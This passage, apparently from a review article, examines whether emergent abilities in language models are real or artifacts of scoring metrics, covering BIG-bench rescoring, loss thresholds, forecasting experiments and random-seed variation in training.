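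The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks the two rules score, which Schaeffer and colleagues do not give. Wei's list has 67 BIG-bench tasks, and 92 percent of those is about 62. If the two rules also score 92 percent of all 210 tasks, or 193, then 32 percent of the tasks under the two rules are emergent (62 of 193), against 29 percent of the rest (5 of 17), and the metric makes almost no difference. If the two rules score only 75 percent of all tasks, the shares are 39 and 10 percent, and the metric matters a great deal.

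The remaining 8 percent are abilities on a hand-labeled list that appeared under two other metrics. Zhao and colleagues misread this figure when they cite Schaeffer and colleagues for the claim that 8 percent of BIG-bench datasets with high breakthroughness "remain emergent". Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore the 8 percent under a continuous metric to see whether the jumps survived. They also rescored only some of the tasks in the 92 percent, so they did not show that all of those jumps would disappear.

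### LaMDA under the Brier score

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored BIG-bench tasks using LaMDA's outputs, which were public. They picked tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple choice grade. When they plotted the Brier score for the same tasks, the jumps disappeared.

This is their most relevant evidence on BIG-bench, but a model's Brier score can improve smoothly without the model getting better at choosing answers. As with cross-entropy, a model that is still guessing can improve its score by becoming less overconfident. On two-option questions, such a model lowers its average score from about 0.50 to 0.25 by going from near-certainty to even odds. This could explain part of the smooth curve.

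*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of partly trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on a similar set, C-Eval. The Brier score, a continuous metric, began to improve early but was no better than random guessing until the model's general training loss fell below a threshold. After that, accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer all improved markedly. So switching to a continuous metric doesn't always remove the threshold, and it helps to mark the chance level on the plot.

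Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created a jump in image models by replacing reconstruction error, which fell smoothly, with a count of the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off.

### Wei's reply

Wei accepted in 2023 that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric, but did not think this made emergence unimportant. For many tasks, people want an exact answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit is of little use, and any scheme for doing so would be arbitrary.

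Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on a theoretical computer science blog, illustrates the point with an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like the hurdle because they require a chain of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. The post adds that before anyone has solved a complex task, it may be unclear which simpler skills to measure.

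An exactly right answer can matter most even if the model improved gradually, which is a good reason to keep using exact match. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, and they say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

Wei's evidence that some curves keep a kink under a continuous metric is a more serious challenge. In LaMDA, cross-entropy on modified_arithmetic is only slightly smoother than the ordinary score. On a task that involves converting phonetic symbols to ordinary spelling, the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. If the kink is real, that task lacks the smooth fall in loss from which Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation starts. However, the kink was judged by eye, on one task in one model family.

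He also cites tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then climbs steeply, and he doubts that another metric would make these curves smooth. The formula supports him, since p^k rises whenever p does. Exact match therefore cannot fall while p is rising unless the errors become less clustered, so the scoring rule alone cannot explain the decline.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that testing too few large models is one cause of apparent jumps. Wei grants that testing more closely spaced model sizes might show a continuous rise, but argues that the flat performance before that rise would still not help anyone predict it. He contrasts this with GPT-4, whose loss on some evaluations OpenAI could predict from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute.

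### What both sides accept

The published positions differ less than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the final version. They state in both versions that language models may still have emergent abilities, and in the final one they allow that some could be real while others come from the metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, likewise concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all.

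Both sides also care about prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and Wei says a smooth substitute would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score that matters, though in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Schaeffer was more confident in public, saying in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". His paper doesn't establish this, because its tests rescored existing models and none used small models to forecast a larger model's score.

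Such a forecast would have to be precise. In the 20-token example, a developer who predicts p = 0.90 for the next model expects an exact match score of 12 percent. The score is 6 percent if p turns out to be 0.87, and 23 percent if it is 0.93.

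## Experiments on whether the jumps are smooth, predictable or random

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models, with one score for each model size. Four or six points are too few to distinguish a steep but gradual rise from a sudden one, and each point usually comes from a single training run. Later researchers measured scores between these points, tried to predict scores, and repeated the same training run hundreds of times.

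### Gradual climbs that start late

Xia and colleagues got more data points by testing models partway through training. They collected checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Meta's OPT models at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six models trained on the same data, 300 billion tokens in total. They scored the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, leaving out tasks with 1,000 or more questions to save computation.

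One experiment compared checkpoints by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. When a small model late in training had the same perplexity as a large model early in training, the two had about the same average accuracy on the 74 tasks. Models of different sizes mostly seemed to improve in the same way as their perplexity fell, with larger models reaching lower perplexity.

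Six of the tasks showed breakthroughs when Xia and colleagues compared only the finished models, but scores on these tasks rose gradually during training. The two largest models they tested, with 30 and 175 billion parameters, differ almost sixfold in size, and checkpoints of the larger one help show how scores change between those sizes. However, scores on single tasks fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, which could hide a modest jump. The gradual improvement had a fairly definite start. Average accuracy on the six tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, and in the two largest models the gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point.

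*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports a similar start on other benchmarks. A team at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Scores improved from the beginning on eight of them. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. All three models stayed near chance on these four until their pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The team also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all scored near chance on the same four benchmarks.

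The scoring rule alone doesn't explain the flat stretch. RACE, a reading-comprehension test, has the same multiple-choice format and all-or-nothing scoring as MMLU, but scores on it improved from the start. The team suspects this is because RACE is easier, since it supplies the passage that contains the answer. The threshold also remained on MMLU and C-Eval under continuous metrics. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) likewise found a threshold on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when models were scored by the probability of the correct answer.

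The evidence from BIG-bench is mixed. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) tested 56 models from many developers with a variant of the Brier score. This variant depends only on the probability of the right option, after rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to one. Under this metric, the rise in performance became smooth on BIG-bench's Persian-QA task but stayed sharp on its arithmetic task and on MMLU.

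These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a score can stay flat, start to rise at some point and then climb gradually. Xia and colleagues' curves are evidence against sudden jumps. The loss experiments are evidence that the rise has a definite starting point, which supports Wei's argument that the flat part doesn't help predict the rise.

A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in model size. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters, N, roughly as follows:

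loss = L∞ + (N₀ ÷ N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants. Loss reaches a threshold η when:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

If η is 2.2, α is 0.3 and L∞ is 1.7, the model needs about 10N₀ parameters. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.6, it needs only about 5.5N₀. This may partly explain why PaLM 62B could do some tasks that GPT-3 175B couldn't, since PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion. But loss values also depend on the choice of text and how a model splits it into tokens, so the 2.2 used here doesn't apply to either family.

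### Filling gaps and forecasting

Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Ye and colleagues used the 56,143 public records to test how predictable BIG-bench scores are. Each record gives a model family, a number of parameters, a task, the number of solved examples in the prompt and a score. They trained a small neural network on about 80 percent of the records, used 10 percent to tune it, and had it predict the scores in the rest. Its predictions were typically off by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

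They also report an R² of 0.94 on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labeled emergent and 0.95 on the others. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Even scores on modified_arithmetic were highly predictable.

The network mostly fills gaps between known results. Suppose it has to predict GPT-3 13B's score on a task with two solved examples in the prompt. The training records will often include the same model's scores on that task with one and three examples, and the scores of larger GPT-3 models. If the jump is already in those records, the network only has to reproduce it.

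R² also overstates how well jumps can be predicted, because much of the variation comes from some tasks being easier than others. Ye and colleagues tried a simple formula that adds one number for the model to another for the task and prompt setting. It reached an R² of 0.71, even though it cannot represent a jump on one task while the others stay flat.

Predictions became less accurate when the researchers withheld larger blocks of results.

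| Results withheld from the network | R² |
|---|---|
| A random tenth of the records | 0.95 |
| All results with three solved examples | 0.93 |
| Whole tasks for whole model families | 0.86 |
| All results for the largest GPT-3 | 0.70 |
| All results for the largest PaLM | 0.15 |

The last two rows are closest to the predictions a developer would want before training a larger model. For the largest PaLM, the typical error was 0.27, too large for the predictions to be useful for most purposes. Predicting this model's performance is a demanding test, because it was the first to show 25 of the 67 BIG-bench abilities on Wei's list and the network had only two smaller PaLM models to learn from. These figures cover all tasks, so they don't show how much of the error came from emergent ones.

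When Ye and colleagues included a tenth of the largest PaLM's results in the network's training data, R² rose to 0.68. Testing a new model on some tasks is therefore a good way to estimate its scores on the rest, but the developer has to build the model first. The network also tended to overestimate scores and sometimes predicted jumps that did not happen.

Wu and Lo tried to forecast the jump in scores using only models below the threshold. They sorted the questions in each task by how well those models did on them, and found that easy and hard questions followed different trends. As training compute increased, scores on hard questions got worse and then improved, while scores on easy questions improved, got worse and then improved again. At first the trends roughly canceled out, keeping the overall score flat. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on easy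 questions started to improve for the second time.

One of the hard MMLU questions asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow", according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to an answer that would be right without "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct answer. A model that has learned some physics but misses the negation can therefore do worse than guessing.

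Sorting the questions this way may have created some of the pattern. If several mid-sized models favored the same option for a bad reason, questions where that option happened to be right would count as easy. Scores on those questions would then fall when better models stopped favoring it.

Wu and Lo made their forecast by fitting separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaging the two, and converting the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. On BIG-bench arithmetic, the S-shaped curve also did fairly well but missed the acceleration.

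To make these forecasts, Wu and Lo located the threshold on the full accuracy curve, including the larger models, and then fitted their curves to everything below it. A developer without the larger models' results wouldn't know that the threshold came next. Wu and Lo also chose the type of curve to match the trends they had seen. For hard questions they used a parabola, which has to keep rising once it has turned upward. A better test would apply the same method to many tasks, including ones where accuracy stays flat, and count the false alarms.

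Snell and colleagues got information more directly from models that score at chance by finetuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models began to improve at a higher pre-training loss, meaning when they were weaker, than models that only saw a few examples in a prompt. With more finetuning data, improvement began in even weaker models.

They finetuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA 3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on varying amounts of data. They then fitted this formula:

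E = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the pre-training loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of finetuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a predicted threshold for a model without finetuning.

The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA showed where the actual thresholds were. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. That margin is larger than it may seem, because on the scaling curve for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, a loss difference of about 0.15 separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion. But most of the errors were well below 0.1.

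Snell and colleagues then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would work. They measured the lead by dividing the compute of the first model above the threshold by the compute of the best model used in the forecast.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3.9 times |
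| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

This is better evidence of real forecasting than Ye and colleagues' result, because the predictions used only models that scored near chance. But the predictions extend only fourfold ahead in compute, which is short compared with the gaps between BIG-bench models. GPT-3's two largest models differ almost fourteenfold in compute, so a prediction from the smaller would not reach the larger. The method also predicts where the rise begins, but not how high the score will go.

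Snell and colleagues made one forecast for a harder task, the programming benchmark APPS. No LLaMA 2 model solved more than 0.16 percent of its problems, including the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because there is no larger LLaMA 2 model.

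### Chance in training

A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Developers of large models usually train one model at each size, so a scaling curve doesn't show whether another seed would have given a different result.

Zhao and colleagues studied this with small transformers. They trained 250 models at each size on a counting task and 200 on an addition task, each with a different seed. They then tested the models on longer problems than they had trained on. In the addition task, for example, the models trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested on length 40.

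Among the random seeds tested on the counting task, seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness (B), and its curve jumped, while seed 205 had the highest linearity (L), and its curve rose steadily. The training data and settings were the same for both. The same seed produces unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes, so no seed is good or bad in itself, and each curve is in effect a series of independent draws, one per size.

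At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer problems and one that hadn't. On the addition task, the share of successful models mostly grew gradually with size. This can still produce a sudden jump if, to take invented numbers, failed models score about 0.02 and successful ones about 0.90.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many seeds | One possible set of single runs |
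|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The average rises evenly, so L and B are both about 4. The single runs have L ≈ 2.1 and B ≈ 56, although the chance of success rose by the same amount at every step. With these odds, a developer who trains one model per size has a 57 percent chance of seeing one clean jump, at any of the four steps, and a 41 percent chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded.

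Zhao and colleagues found real size thresholds. On the addition task, successful models appeared abruptly once the network had three layers. On the counting task, one-layer models failed the longer problems at every width. But most models succeeded only at sizes well above the minimum, so the size at which a single curve jumps can be much larger than the size the task needs.

The addition models still fell into two clusters when the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, so exact string match did not create the clusters. This measure is continuous but still reflects a single bad mistake.

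On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the researchers made the models wider. The successful models kept improving throughout, but the average dipped because a smaller share of models succeeded. Wei had said that a change of metric was unlikely to smooth out curves that fall and then climb steeply. A change in the chance of success could also cause such curves.

A grammar experiment suggests that the clusters differ in which rule the models apply. Models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The training questions fit both rules. On sentences where the rules give different answers, most models with three layers scored around 70 percent. With six layers, most scored 100 percent and some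 scored zero, which suggests that the larger models applied a rule more consistently, though not always the correct one.

Zhao and colleagues ran a test on a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU data. With 5 percent MMLU data, most models scored near zero. With 10 percent, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all 80 scored around 25 percent or better. The version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with only 10 percent MMLU data. In the smaller model, the losses on MMLU answers also split at 10 percent, and a statistical test showed that they were very unlikely to form a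 single cluster.

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The models near zero were failing to answer in the required format, and many in the higher cluster had learned the format but little else. This experiment therefore shows that chance can affect whether a model gives valid answers. The threshold at a loss of 2.2 is different because it is where models already scoring 25 percent began to do better.

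Nobody has run this kind of test on full-scale pretraining, because training hundreds of models the size of GPT-3 would cost far too much. The Qwen experiment is a limited substitute because most of each model kept its original training, so the 80 versions differed much less at the start than 80 new models would.

There is some evidence that chance matters less in larger models. The three models from the Tsinghua and Zhipu team began to improve on the same four benchmarks at about the same loss. If luck had a large effect on those benchmarks, at least one of the models might have started much later. But three models are too few to rule out a smaller effect. If one training run in five failed to learn a task, three runs would all succeed about half the time.
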